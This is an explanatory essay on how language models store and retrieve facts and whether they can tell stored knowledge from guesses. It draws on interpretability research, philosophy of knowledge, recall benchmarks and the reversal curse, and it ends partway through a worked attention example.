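# Whether language models can distinguish knowing a fact from having seen text about it

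## How a language model stores and retrieves a fact

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers train it on trillions of words. Everything it can state about the world comes from that text, apart from what a user types in or a search tool fetches. A person can often distinguish a fact they know from a claim they only remember reading. Whether a language model has a comparable internal distinction depends on how it stores and retrieves facts.

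Take a simple case. Given the words "Barack Obama was born in the city of", a capable model continues with "Honolulu".

### From words to probabilities

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Common words are usually single tokens, while rarer names are split into several. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the sprinter Pietro Mennea, whose name becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". The Llama 3 models, which many experiments on this question use, have a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens (Llama Team at Meta, 2024, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*).

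Each token then becomes a list of numbers. In the Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, the list has 4,096 entries, and each of the model's 32 layers revises it in turn. Researchers call the list at a given layer the token's hidden state. If each of the eight words in the Obama prompt is one token, a single pass through the model produces 8 × 32 × 4,096 numbers, a little over a million. Any internal sign of whether the model knows the answer has to be in those numbers or in the intermediate results the layers use to compute them.

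The layers follow a design called the transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*. Every layer has two parts. Attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, with weights that the layer computes from the hidden states themselves; through it, the position of "Obama" can take in the "Barack" before it. The other part, a feed-forward network (often called an MLP), works on each position separately. Both parts add their output to the hidden state and leave the old contents in the sum:

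$$x^{\ell} = x^{\ell-1} + a^{\ell} + m^{\ell}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is a token's hidden state after layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ is what attention adds and $m^{\ell}$ is what the feed-forward network adds.

After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state of the final token, "of", into one score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax converts the scores $z$ into probabilities:

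$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose only three tokens were possible, and "Honolulu" scored 5, "Chicago" 3 and "Boston" 1. Softmax would give them probabilities of about 87%, 12% and just under 2%. The probabilities add up to 1 for any prompt, so the same arithmetic produces a next word whether the prompt is about a president or an invented person.

The model's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that govern all these operations. They stay fixed while the model answers, whereas the model computes new hidden states for every prompt. A stored fact is therefore in the weights, while a hidden state contains only what the model has used them to compute for the current prompt so far.

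### Where the weights come from

Pretraining sets most of a model's weights. At each position in a training text, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the training algorithm shifts the weights slightly to make the token that actually follows more probable. The usual penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, which is about 4.6 for a probability of 1% and about 0.1 for 90%. The penalty does not depend on whether the text is correct. A page that places Obama's birth in Honolulu and one that places it in Kenya each push the weights towards their own wording.

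Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens of text. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes a more recent family of open models, all but the smallest of which were trained on 15 to 22 trillion tokens. The data pipelines behind that family produced roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text, so part of what a model has "seen" is now text that other models wrote.

How much of the training data covers a topic affects how well a model recalls facts about it. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) tested 16 models from four families and found that the quality of factual recall followed an S-shaped curve in a combination of model size and the topic's share of the training data, which together explained about 60% of the variation. The tests used scholarly references, where fabricated answers are easy to catch, and other kinds of fact may follow a different curve.

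A pretrained model continues text, so it may well answer a question with more questions. Post-training makes it behave like an assistant. In the recipe Türkoğlu (2026) describes in *Large Language Models*, people write sample answers for the model to imitate and then rank answers the model generates. A second model learns to predict the rankings, and its scores guide further changes to the weights. The K2 Team also trained its largest model by having it act in simulated environments where a program scored the outcome. One of the five domains it trained this way combined following instructions with abstention, or declining to answer.

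Post-training uses far less text than pretraining. The main supervised stage for the largest K2-Horizon model used 330 billion tokens, about 2% of its pretraining total, and the K2 Team attributes most of the model's knowledge to pretraining. An assistant thus gets its facts mostly from pretraining and its manner of answering mostly from post-training. If a pretrained model has some internal signal of what it knows, post-training could teach it to act on that signal or to sound sure regardless of it.

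### The three steps of recall

Researchers usually treat a fact as a triple: a subject (Barack Obama), a relation (was born in the city of) and an attribute (Honolulu). The standard account of how a transformer gets from the first two to the third is that of Geva and colleagues. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, condense it as follows:

1. Early layers enrich the hidden state of the subject with information about the subject.
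2. Attention in the middle layers carries this information to the last position in the prompt, here the word "of".
3. Upper layers extract the attribute that the relation calls for.

The enrichment happens at the last token of the subject. Each position can use only the text up to that point, so in "Barack Obama" the full name is first available at "Obama". To see what information was there, Geva and colleagues took the hidden state partway through the model and converted it into word scores, as if it had come from the final layer. For "Iron Man", GPT-2 (a 1.5-billion-parameter model) gave high scores to "Marvel", "Ultron", "Avenger" and "Stark". Close to half of the top 50 tokens for a typical subject also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about it. Switching off the early feed-forward networks at that position reduced this share by about 88%, while switching off attention there reduced it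 by less than 30%. On this evidence, the early feed-forward networks supply most of the model's information about a subject, and they add a lot of it at once, before the particular question has any effect.

To study the later steps, the researchers blocked attention from the last position to other parts of the prompt, a few layers at a time. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the correct answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the remaining words lowered it by 35 to 45%, with the largest drop in earlier layers. The original account therefore treats the relation as a separate step. The relation, such as "was born in the city of", reaches the last position first, and the last position then extracts the matching attribute from the subject. In 68% of the GPT-2 prompts, at least one attention layer delivered the model's eventual answer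 to the last position as its top-scoring word. The same word had ranked around thousandth on average in the subject's hidden state, so attention was selecting it from many other associations.

These findings all come from prompts that the models completed correctly, so they don't show what happens inside a model when it gets a fact wrong.

Later work supports this general account but shows that the details vary between models. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a similar circuit in two of Google's Gemma 2 models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) compared several model families and found that early feed-forward networks matter most in GPT and Llama models, while early attention layers matter most in models based on Alibaba's Qwen.

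The most serious complication is where a fact is stored. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for the smallest set of layers that the subject must pass through before the model can answer. The subject's hidden state was ready after layer 5 on average in Llama 3.1 8B and after layer 8 in Qwen3 8B, which fits the idea of early enrichment. But a typical fact needed several layers, often with gaps between them. For about four facts in five, they could also force the model to reach the same answer through a different and deeper set of layers. They call the view that facts sit in particular feed-forward layers "simplistic and misleading". The proposed order of events in retrieval has held up better than any proposed location for the fact, and checking one location to find out whether a model knows something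 would probably fail.

### Probes, AUROC and calibration

Most attempts examine hidden states instead, usually with a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from a hidden state. To train one, a researcher runs the model on many prompts, records the hidden state at a chosen layer and token, and labels each case, for instance by whether the model's answer was right. The classifier, often just a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries, learns to predict the label and is then tested on new cases. Cheang and colleagues typically trained theirs on 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong answers and tested them on 200 of each. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the hidden state, but not that the model uses it.

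AUROC, the common score for such a signal, is the probability that the signal rates a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.0.

A model is well calibrated if its confidence scores match how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers to which it assigns 70% confidence are correct. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score would therefore leave AUROC unchanged but make a well-calibrated model poorly calibrated.

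### Four cases

Suppose first that a fact never appeared in the training text. Cheang and colleagues use the prompt "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of", with a subject about whom the model has no relevant knowledge, and a model may well answer "Portland". The answer is at least a city, and there is a mechanical reason for that. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, found attention components that read the relation and largely ignore the subject, and that raise the scores of many attributes of the right type. With nothing stored about the person, these components can still supply a plausible city. (Their preliminary results suggest that the separation is less clean in larger models.)

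A model may also fail to retrieve a fact that was in its training text. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, taught the same invented capitals to two copies of a small model, always in sentences such as "The capital of X is Y". Both copies could complete those sentences almost perfectly. One copy had earlier been trained on other facts phrased in five different ways. When prompted with "- Capital of X:", a form new to both, that copy gave the right capital for 97.7% of the facts and the other copy for none. The capitals were still in the second copy's weights. When the researchers replaced its hidden state just before the answer with the one from the familiar sentence, its score on the new form rose from zero to 96.3%. Full-sized models have comparable gaps with real facts. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*,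 describe a model that can name the Boardwalk club when asked where the band Oasis played its first gig, but cannot name the band when asked who played its first gig there.

Obama and Honolulu make the easy case, a fact that is both retrievable and true.

Some falsehoods appear often in training data. Many web pages, for example, have claimed that Obama was born in Kenya, and pretraining treats those sentences like any others. A model can also give a false answer without having seen a false claim. Obama's name often appears near "Chicago", where he lived and worked for years, and Cheang and colleagues point out that a model can draw on this association to wrongly complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". The same association would help the model answer correctly if it were asked where he taught law.

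The three steps suggest which of these cases a model could tell apart from its internal state. The early layers have little stored information to add to Brenda Johnston's name, so her hidden state might well differ from Obama's. The invented capitals are harder to detect because the subject is familiar, the fact is in the weights and the failure occurs at the request. Honolulu and Chicago are harder still to tell apart. The same attention can retrieve both answers from a subject the model has stored a lot about, and the training rule strengthened both associations without distinguishing true sentences from false ones. A familiarity signal could therefore separate Johnston from Obama without separating Honolulu from Chicago.

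## Seeing, storing and knowing a fact

A model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Honolulu" has produced a fact that probably appeared many times in its training text. Whether it knows the fact depends on what knowing requires beyond producing it. Philosophers have several answers, most of which need adjusting to apply to a neural network. Researchers who test models tend to use narrower notions they can measure, such as whether a model has stored a fact and whether it can answer questions about it.

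### Definitions of knowledge

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology*, philosophers in the 1960s generally agreed that knowing something requires at least that the claim is true, that the person believes it, and that the person is justified in believing it. The justification condition is there to exclude lucky guesses, but in 1963 Edmund Gettier argued that a belief can meet all three conditions and still be true by luck. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, illustrate the problem with John, who looks at a field and concludes that there is a sheep in it. The animal he sees is a dog, but a sheep is standing out of his sight. John's belief is true and he has a reason for it, yet most people would hesitate to say he knew there was a sheep in the field.

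Reliabilists look instead at how a belief came about. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Frank Ramsey with the first version, in 1931, which defines knowledge as true belief that is certain and comes from a reliable process. Suppose a model says that the unknown Brenda Johnston was born in Portland, and this happens to be right. The components that supplied "Portland" would have supplied a city for any name, so the answer wouldn't count as knowledge. "Honolulu" would count if the model usually gets the birthplaces of famous people right. Whether an answer counts depends largely on how one describes the process, since the same model may be reliable on presidents and unreliable on minor footballers. Reliabilism also doesn't require the knower to be able to tell a reliable answer from a lucky one, so a model could know a fact in this sense without having knowledge awareness, the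 ability to tell whether it can answer correctly.

Fierro and colleagues worked out what a language model would have to do to meet each of five philosophical definitions of knowledge. They count a model as believing a claim if its confidence in the claim is high compared with the alternatives, because a model gives some probability to almost any grammatical sentence. They also asked philosophers and computer scientists to rate each definition from 1 to 5. In the table, ratings of 4 or 5 count as agreement and ratings of 1 or 2 as disagreement.

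| Knowledge is... | What a model would need | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| true belief that fits one's other beliefs | confidence in the claim and all that follows from it, and in nothing that contradicts it | 49% disagree | 52% agree |
| justified true belief | confidence, plus sound reasoning or a training document that supports the claim | 47% agree, 34% disagree | 57% agree |
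| a basic state that nothing simpler explains | an identifiable store of known claims | 84% disagree | 57% disagree |
| true belief that comes from aiming at the truth | evidence that only truthfulness led the model to the claim | 62% agree | 57% agree |
| belief that leads to correct predictions | probable confidence in the claim and in the relevant claims that follow from it | 60% disagree | 36% disagree, 31% agree |

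The survey had 105 respondents, about half of them philosophers and a little over a third computer scientists, so each percentage is based on a few dozen people. They rated short statements of the definitions. For example, the statement of the first definition left out the demanding part about everything that follows from a belief.

A model can know a fact by one definition but not by another. Fierro and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B about platypuses, and it correctly answered that they are mammals and have fur. But it also answered that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses do, which together imply that a platypus is not a mammal. By the first definition, the model therefore did not know that platypuses are mammals. It did know by the second, because it could explain the classification in correct steps, and by the fifth, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is right nearly all the time.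 The first definition seems too strict for people as well, since many would give the same two answers about eggs without noticing the conflict.

When asked whether language models know things now, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes. Among the computer scientists, 31% said no and 34% said yes. In each group, more people said that models could know things in theory (24% of philosophers and 55% of computer scientists).

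The fourth definition, the most popular among the philosophers, comes closest to the difference between knowing a fact and having seen it in writing. Fierro and colleagues suggest testing this definition by tracing an answer to the training data that states it, then checking, perhaps with a probe, whether the model distinguishes reliable training text from unreliable text. They also suggest looking for separate mechanisms for recall and guessing. Finding either would be evidence of something in the model that exposure to a sentence alone doesn't provide.

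The KaBLE benchmark, by Mirac Suzgun and colleagues, tests a separate ability, which is how well a model handles the words "know" and "believe". Some items take the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", where the right answer is yes even if X is false. Of the 24 models tested, those released from May 2024 onwards were on average 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one, according to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025). *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) found with ten open models that much of this is confusion about the task, because the models check whether X is true. Telling the models not to fact-check raised their accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7%, averaged over "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain". These items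 concern a belief the user has just stated, so a model could answer every one correctly and still be unable to tell which facts it can recall itself.

### Learning from other people's words

We can't conclude that a language model doesn't know a fact just because the model learned it from text. People also learn most of what they know from others. For example, hardly anyone who knows where Obama was born witnessed his birth. Philosophers call learning from what others say or write testimony. Gelfert (2018), in *Testimony*, reports that most philosophers accept it as an important source of knowledge, though they disagree about how and when it works.

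A better argument is about justification. Reductionists, beginning with David Hume, hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think a speaker reliable, and that these reasons can't ultimately rest on more testimony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives the example of a friend who says he has a new puppy. You have such a reason if you visited after earlier announcements of this kind and found a puppy each time. A model trained only on text can't check claims this way. It can only compare texts with other texts, so on a strict reductionist view it would gain no knowledge from them.

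But people often fail this standard too. A three-year-old hasn't checked a parent's record for accuracy, and no adult has the time to confirm most of history or medicine. Non-reductionists therefore hold that a hearer may believe what someone says unless there is good reason to doubt it. Their critics reply that this would entitle you to believe a random blogger, as long as you had no evidence against the post.

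Even the more generous view sets requirements that are difficult for a model to meet. Thomas Reid, an early non-reductionist, thought people naturally have some sense of when not to trust a speaker, and some of his successors require the hearer to stay alert for reasons to doubt. Pretraining treats true and false sentences alike and includes no such check. Pages that contradict a hoax will still weaken its influence on the model, so the outcome depends partly on how much text there is on each side. A model might also pick up cues to reliability, because they help it predict what kind of text comes next. Experiments are needed to determine whether its internal signals follow the truth or only what it can recall.

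People often forget where they learned a fact, so remembering the source doesn't reliably separate what people know from what a model has stored. The philosopher Alvin Goldman described Sally, who reads in the science section of the *New York Times* that broccoli is good for her. A year later she still believes it but has forgotten where she read it. Goldman thinks she still knows it, and that we have forgotten the original evidence for most of what we know from memory. He then changes the story so that Sally's only source was the *National Enquirer*, a tabloid. In this version she doesn't know it, although her belief and her feeling of remembering are the same.

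Some philosophers want to explain the difference by something true of Sally today rather than by her history. Sakuragi (2024), in *Successfully remembering a belief and the problem of forgotten evidence*, argues that keeping a belief takes a set of related dispositions, and that someone who lost all the grounds for a belief would usually lose the belief too. If that's right, the two Sallys probably differ now in ways the story leaves out. On either account, someone can forget the source of a fact and still know it, so a model's lack of a record of its sources doesn't settle whether it knows the fact. The feeling of remembering isn't a reliable guide to the quality of the source, and a signal of familiarity inside a model could have the same weakness.

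### From exposure to answers

These arguments depend on justification and belief, and researchers have no agreed way to measure either in a model. Researchers can make more progress by separating several things that people often call knowledge. Exposure means that the training data included text stating the fact. Encoding means that the weights store the fact, so that the model can complete it in a context like the one it was trained on. Recall means producing the encoded fact in answer to a question, without the original context as a cue. A model has usable knowledge of the fact when it can recall the fact in answer to differently worded and reversed questions.

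Exposure is hard to study in most commercial models because their developers don't publish the training data. Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, used nanochat, a family of small models trained on a public set of about 97 million educational web pages. They took roughly 14,000 questions from two standard collections, Natural Questions and SQuAD. For each question, they searched the pages for the known answer and had another model check whether the surrounding passage answered the question. They found passages that answered 66% of the questions from Natural Questions and 71% of those from SQuAD.

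A nanochat model with 1.9 billion parameters answered 19.6% of the supported Natural Questions items with exactly the expected words, but only 0.8% of the unsupported ones. For SQuAD, the figures were 11.4% and 1.5%. In the models with around 2 billion parameters, accuracy was more than twice as high on questions whose answer appeared in more than 50 of the retrieved pages as on those whose answer appeared in one to five. The 561-million-parameter models answered almost nothing correctly, however often the answer had appeared.

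Some of the difference may come from the questions. Answers that turn up on many pages tend to concern popular topics and may be easier to guess. One unsupported question asks who won "last year's" college basketball tournament, which has no fixed answer. Gu and colleagues gave the models a passage containing the answer to each SQuAD question, and even then one of the largest models scored 77.9% on supported questions and 73.7% on unsupported ones. If the supported questions are easier, that would explain a gap of a few points, but hardly the gap between 19.6% and 0.8%.

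It is very hard for these models to answer without exposure, but exposure is far from enough. The best of the nanochat models answered about 28% of the supported Natural Questions items when a second model judged the answers more leniently. When it could read a relevant 200-word extract from the training pages, its score rose to about 53%. The experiment can't show whether the model never stored the remaining answers or stored them but failed to retrieve them.

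### Stored facts that models cannot recall

Calderon and colleagues designed the WikiProfile benchmark to separate these two kinds of failure, and Google Research published a summary of the results in August 2026. The benchmark contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with answers that should be hard to guess and unlikely to change over time. Each fact has ten tasks. The team tested 13 models from five families, collecting eight responses to each task.

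Two of the tasks test encoding. In one, the model sees the Wikipedia text up to the answer, typically about 100 words, and continues it. In the other, the last sentence of that text is turned into a question. Four more tasks are ordinary questions without the article. Two are direct, such as where Oasis played their first gig, and two are reversed, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The last four are multiple-choice versions.

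A question's grade is the share of clearly right or wrong responses that were right:

$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q}$$

Here $c_q$ is the number of correct responses to question $q$ and $i_q$ the number of incorrect ones. Five right and three wrong give a grade of 0.625, which passes, since the threshold is anything above 0.5. For a fact $f$, let $\mathcal{E}_f$ be the two encoding tasks and $\mathcal{Q}_f$ the four questions. The two definitions are then:

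$$\text{encoded: } \exists\, q \in \mathcal{E}_f \text{ with } g(q) > 0.5 \qquad\quad \text{known: } \forall\, q \in \mathcal{Q}_f,\; g(q) > 0.5$$

A fact counts as encoded if the model passes even once, because reproducing it once in a helpful context is evidence that it is in the weights. It counts as known, which corresponds to usable knowledge, only if the model passes all four questions, so passing just the direct ones is not enough.

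Calderon and colleagues tested the questions with and without thinking, by which they mean letting the model generate intermediate steps before it answers. They always measured encoding without thinking, so that a model couldn't work out an answer it had not stored. Each fact then gets one of five profiles:

- encoding failure, where the model has not stored the fact and cannot answer even with thinking;
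- recall failure, where it has stored the fact but cannot answer even with thinking;
- direct recall, where it has stored the fact and answers without thinking;
- recall with thinking, where it has stored the fact but needs to think first;
- inference without encoding, where it shows no sign of having stored the fact but answers after thinking, perhaps by combining other facts or making a good guess.

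Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 26–34% without thinking and 11–12% with thinking. In the weaker Gemma 3 family, going from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters cut encoding failures from 85% of facts to 23%. Recall failures became a larger share of the errors, as the increase in size improved storage much more than retrieval.

The difference is clearest for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of facts from the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of facts from the most-visited fifth. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. So when such a model gets an obscure fact wrong, the fact is often in its weights. The encoding gap between rare and popular facts was much wider in smaller models, which fits the poor results of the small nanochat models on rarely stated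 answers.

Part of the overall gap comes from the definitions. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each task would pass at least one of two encoding tasks 99% of the time, but would pass all four questions only about 66% of the time. These rates are close to the real ones, even though every task is equally hard for this hypothetical model. Real passes and failures on the same fact will tend to go together, which makes the effect smaller. GPT-5 does have a recall problem, since it failed on about 17% of the facts it had encoded even when only direct questions counted. But it may still have answered some questions about the facts included in the headline figure of "26–34% not recalled".

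The encoding test also depends on behaviour. A hundred words of context might help a model infer an answer as well as remember it, although choosing hard-to-guess answers and banning thinking should limit this. Encoding rates may well be lower for facts from company reports or local newspapers than for facts from Wikipedia, which are relatively prominent and likely to be included in training.

### Text memorised word for word

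The best demonstration that a model can memorise text without being able to use it comes from an experiment in which the researchers controlled all the training data. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and city of work. In the simplest version, each person had one six-sentence biography, which gave the facts in that order. One biography begins "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996." and ends with Anya's job at Meta Platforms in Menlo Park.

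Allen-Zhu and Li trained small models from scratch on all the biographies. They then fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on questions and answers about half of the people and tested them on the other half. The models had learned the biographies almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each fact correctly more than 99% of the time. But they answered only 9.7% of the questions about the other half correctly. Most of their correct answers were birth dates, which always followed the name in the biographies, and they got only 33% of those right. Larger models and as many as 1,350 passes over the data didn't solve the problem.

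Varying the text while keeping the facts the same raised accuracy. With five biographies per person, accuracy rose to 96.6% when both the wording and the sentence order varied, 70% when the same six sentences appeared in different orders, and 41% when only the wording varied.

In models trained on one biography per person, a probe placed early in the text could predict the employer only about 2% of the time, and its accuracy stayed low until the word just before the employer's name. With five varied biographies per person, a probe could predict all six facts almost perfectly from the first position tested, before the biography had stated any of them. The first kind of model had in effect learned that someone born on October 2, 1996 who went to MIT works at Meta, while the second had attached the employer to the person's name.

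A question such as "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?" includes the name but none of the earlier sentences from the original paragraph. In Geva and colleagues' account of recall, attention can carry the employer from the name to the end of the question only if the early layers have already added it at the name. In the first kind of model, they haven't. The employer is still stored in the weights, but the model produces it only when given the original paragraph.

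When Allen-Zhu and Li gave only some people varied biographies, accuracy also improved for people who had just one. Jang and colleagues found the same benefit with invented capitals. This carry-over between facts may be why Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of phrasing in 104 statistical comparisons. Large models have been trained on so many ways of stating facts that new wording rarely prevents them from recalling one, though reversing the direction of the question often does.

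Mixing questions into the original training also helped. When training included questions about half of the people from the start, models correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the others, even with only one biography per person. The models first learned facts from the questions and only later connected them with the biographies, which Allen-Zhu and Li compare to studying to pass a test.

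*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reuses invented people partly because no fact in their biographies follows from the others, so a correct answer has to come from recall and not from reasoning. The drawback is that the models are small and the biographies are more uniform than anything on the web. Real facts about well-known people already appear in many wordings and orders, so the near-total failure of the single-biography models is most relevant to facts that appear in only one form in a model's training data. The experiment still shows that testing whether a model has memorised a passage is not enough to tell whether it knows the facts in it, because such a test would give the same result for the model that scored 9.7% and the one that scored 96.6%.

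### The reversal curse

Training a model on varied wordings of a fact isn't enough for it to recall the fact in both directions if every version mentions the two halves in the same order. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on statements about invented celebrities, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", using 30 paraphrases of each fact that all kept the same order. For facts that put the description first, as in this example, the largest version of GPT-3 gave the right name 96.7% of the time when prompted with the description, but the right description only 0.1% of the time when prompted with the name.

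The model did no better when it was trained with the name first and had to produce the name from the description. The correct name was no more probable than a random name from the same data. Including other facts in both orders, which might have taught the model that such statements can be reversed, didn't help either.

The pretraining rule makes this less surprising, because training on "A is B" makes B more probable after A, but nothing in that sentence makes A more probable after B. The failure is also not one of logic, since models easily work out the reverse when "A is B" is in the prompt and attention can reach both halves.

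Real facts follow the same pattern less strictly. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent's name, it could identify the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son. Berglund and colleagues treat this result as tentative because they couldn't check in which order the training data stated each fact.

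Changes to training can reduce the problem. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model trained with a different objective, scored about 80% on a reversal test where Llama scored zero. Modifying how Llama was fine-tuned added about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on every text both forwards and backwards, keeping units such as names intact, and reversal scores improved greatly. They argue that more ordinary data won't remove the problem, because most facts are rare and many will never appear in both orders.

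Calderon and colleagues interpret the reversal curse as a failure of recall. When it answered without thinking, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts on direct questions and 74% on reversed ones. The disadvantage disappeared on multiple-choice questions, where nine of the 13 models did better on the reversed questions and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues argue that if models can pick out the right answer, they must have stored the connection in both directions and merely have trouble producing it.

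That conclusion is a little too strong. A multiple-choice question about the Boardwalk club lists Oasis as an option, so the model can use the forward connection, from Oasis to the Boardwalk, to check whether that option matches. It wouldn't need a connection from the club to the band. The result shows that the fact is in the weights and that the right cue retrieves it, so "failure of recall" is a fair description, but it doesn't show that a backward connection exists. Berglund and colleagues found no sign of one in their fine-tuned models.

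This makes it harder for a model to judge its own knowledge. The questions "Do you know where Oasis played their first gig?" and "Do you know who played their first gig at the Boardwalk?" concern the same fact, but the correct answer can be yes to one and no to the other. A useful signal of knowledge would therefore have to depend on the question as well as on what the weights contain.

### Recovering facts by thinking

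Thinking helps most where direct recall is weakest. In the models trained to think before answering, it recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, and 5–15% of those that were not encoded. With thinking, GPT-5 gained 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones, which reduced the difference between them from about 9 points to 2. Gemini 3 Pro gained 20.1 points on rare facts and 11.3 on popular ones.

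It isn't obvious why thinking should help with a question like where Oasis first played, which has no steps to work through. Calderon and colleagues think it more likely that intermediate text helps a model reach the stored fact than that the model infers the answer from other things it has stored. A person with a name on the tip of their tongue may similarly find it by thinking about related things. Thinking could also help by producing more varied answers, so that a right one turns up more often by chance, but that would make the answers less consistent. When these models thought first, they gave the right answer more consistently across the eight attempts.

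The difference between encoded and unencoded facts supports this, but not decisively. A model that hasn't stored a fact has probably stored less about its subject, so inference would also fail more often for unencoded facts. The strongest models also have few unencoded facts. If GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro have encoded 95–98% of 2,150 facts, only about 40 to 110 are left.

The strongest models could recall between 10% and 20% of the facts only by thinking, which takes extra time and computing power. To think only when needed, a model would have to distinguish facts that are stored in its weights but that it can't yet recall from facts it never stored.

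## The argument that every token is processed in the same way

Some writers argue that no transformer could tell what it knows from what it doesn't, whatever its training. Their reasoning usually runs as follows:

1. Attention and the other layers apply the same function, with the same weights, to every token.
2. Nothing in the input marks how well training covered a token or a name.
3. So the model computes a well-attested fact and a guess in the same way.
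4. So the model has no internal signal of its own ignorance.

If this argument is right, a model produces "Honolulu" for Barack Obama and "Portland" for the unknown Brenda Johnston by the same mechanism, and a probe would find no signal that distinguishes knowledge from a guess.

### Published versions

Ackermann and Emanuilov give the clearest statement of the argument in *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025), a reply to OpenAI researchers who had blamed hallucination on tests that reward guessing. In their view, a transformer has no "structures associated with epistemic gating", meaning no part that could hold back an unfounded answer. They also say it cannot have "an internal representation of what it knows and does not know". Their earlier paper, *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025), describes the model as having "no option to suspend, defer, or abstain".

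*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also claims that "LLMs lack metacognition entirely", where metacognition means monitoring one's own thinking. *Position* (2026), a paper on memory in AI, supports a version of premise 2. It says that models "lack episodic metadata about their knowledge", so they have no record of where or when they learned something. IvY (2026) uses the strongest wording, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that describes invention and genuine retrieval as "indistinguishable by any internal mechanism accessible during inference" and calls this a formal limit. IvY developed the idea in conversations between two Claude models and tested it by asking a model five questions, most of them about itself, under different instructions. The post includes no measurements of any model's internal states.

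Ackermann and Emanuilov cite an experiment in which they attached an external program, the Licensing Oracle, to a model. The program checks the model's claims against a structured database and blocks those it can't confirm. They report that it prevented every false answer. But an external check would be just as useful for a model that had a perfect internal signal and didn't use it, so this result is weak evidence about what is inside the model.

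A model must always produce some text, but this also gives the argument little support, because that text can be "I don't know". Ackermann and Emanuilov anticipate this reply and call a learned abstention "just another token sequence", but that description applies equally to an answer such as "Honolulu". The relevant question is whether the model's internal state leads it to say "I don't know" in the right cases. They also accept that a low probability for a token indicates "a lack of statistical precedent". An internal sign that training supplied little precedent would help detect ignorance, even if it had no direct connection to truth.

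### One function, different states

To see whether the conclusion follows, we need the details of attention. In each layer, several attention heads work side by side. A head multiplies every token's hidden state by three fixed tables of weights, which gives each token a query, a key and a value. The head then scores how well the query of token $i$ matches the key of each token $j$ up to that point, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and adds up the values in proportion:

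$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$$

Here $q$, $k$ and $v$ are the queries, keys and values, $d$ is the length of a query, and $o_i$ is the head's output for token $i$.

The head uses the same three tables for every token, so premise 1 is close to the truth, but it is not literally true of some large models. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model has 128 alternative feed-forward networks in each layer, and a router picks four of them for each token. Only about 5.1 billion of the model's 116.8 billion parameters act on any one token. But the router applies the same rule to every token, so a defender of the argument could reword the premise.

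The trouble comes in the step from premise 1 to premise 3. Suppose the last word of a prompt attends to just two tokens, the subject's name and the word "born". For a subject that training covered well, let the match scores be 4 for the name and 0 for "born". Since $e^4 \approx 54.6$ and $e^0 = 1$, the weights are

$$\frac{54.6}{54.6 + 1} \approx 0.98 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{54.6 + 1} \approx 0.02.$$

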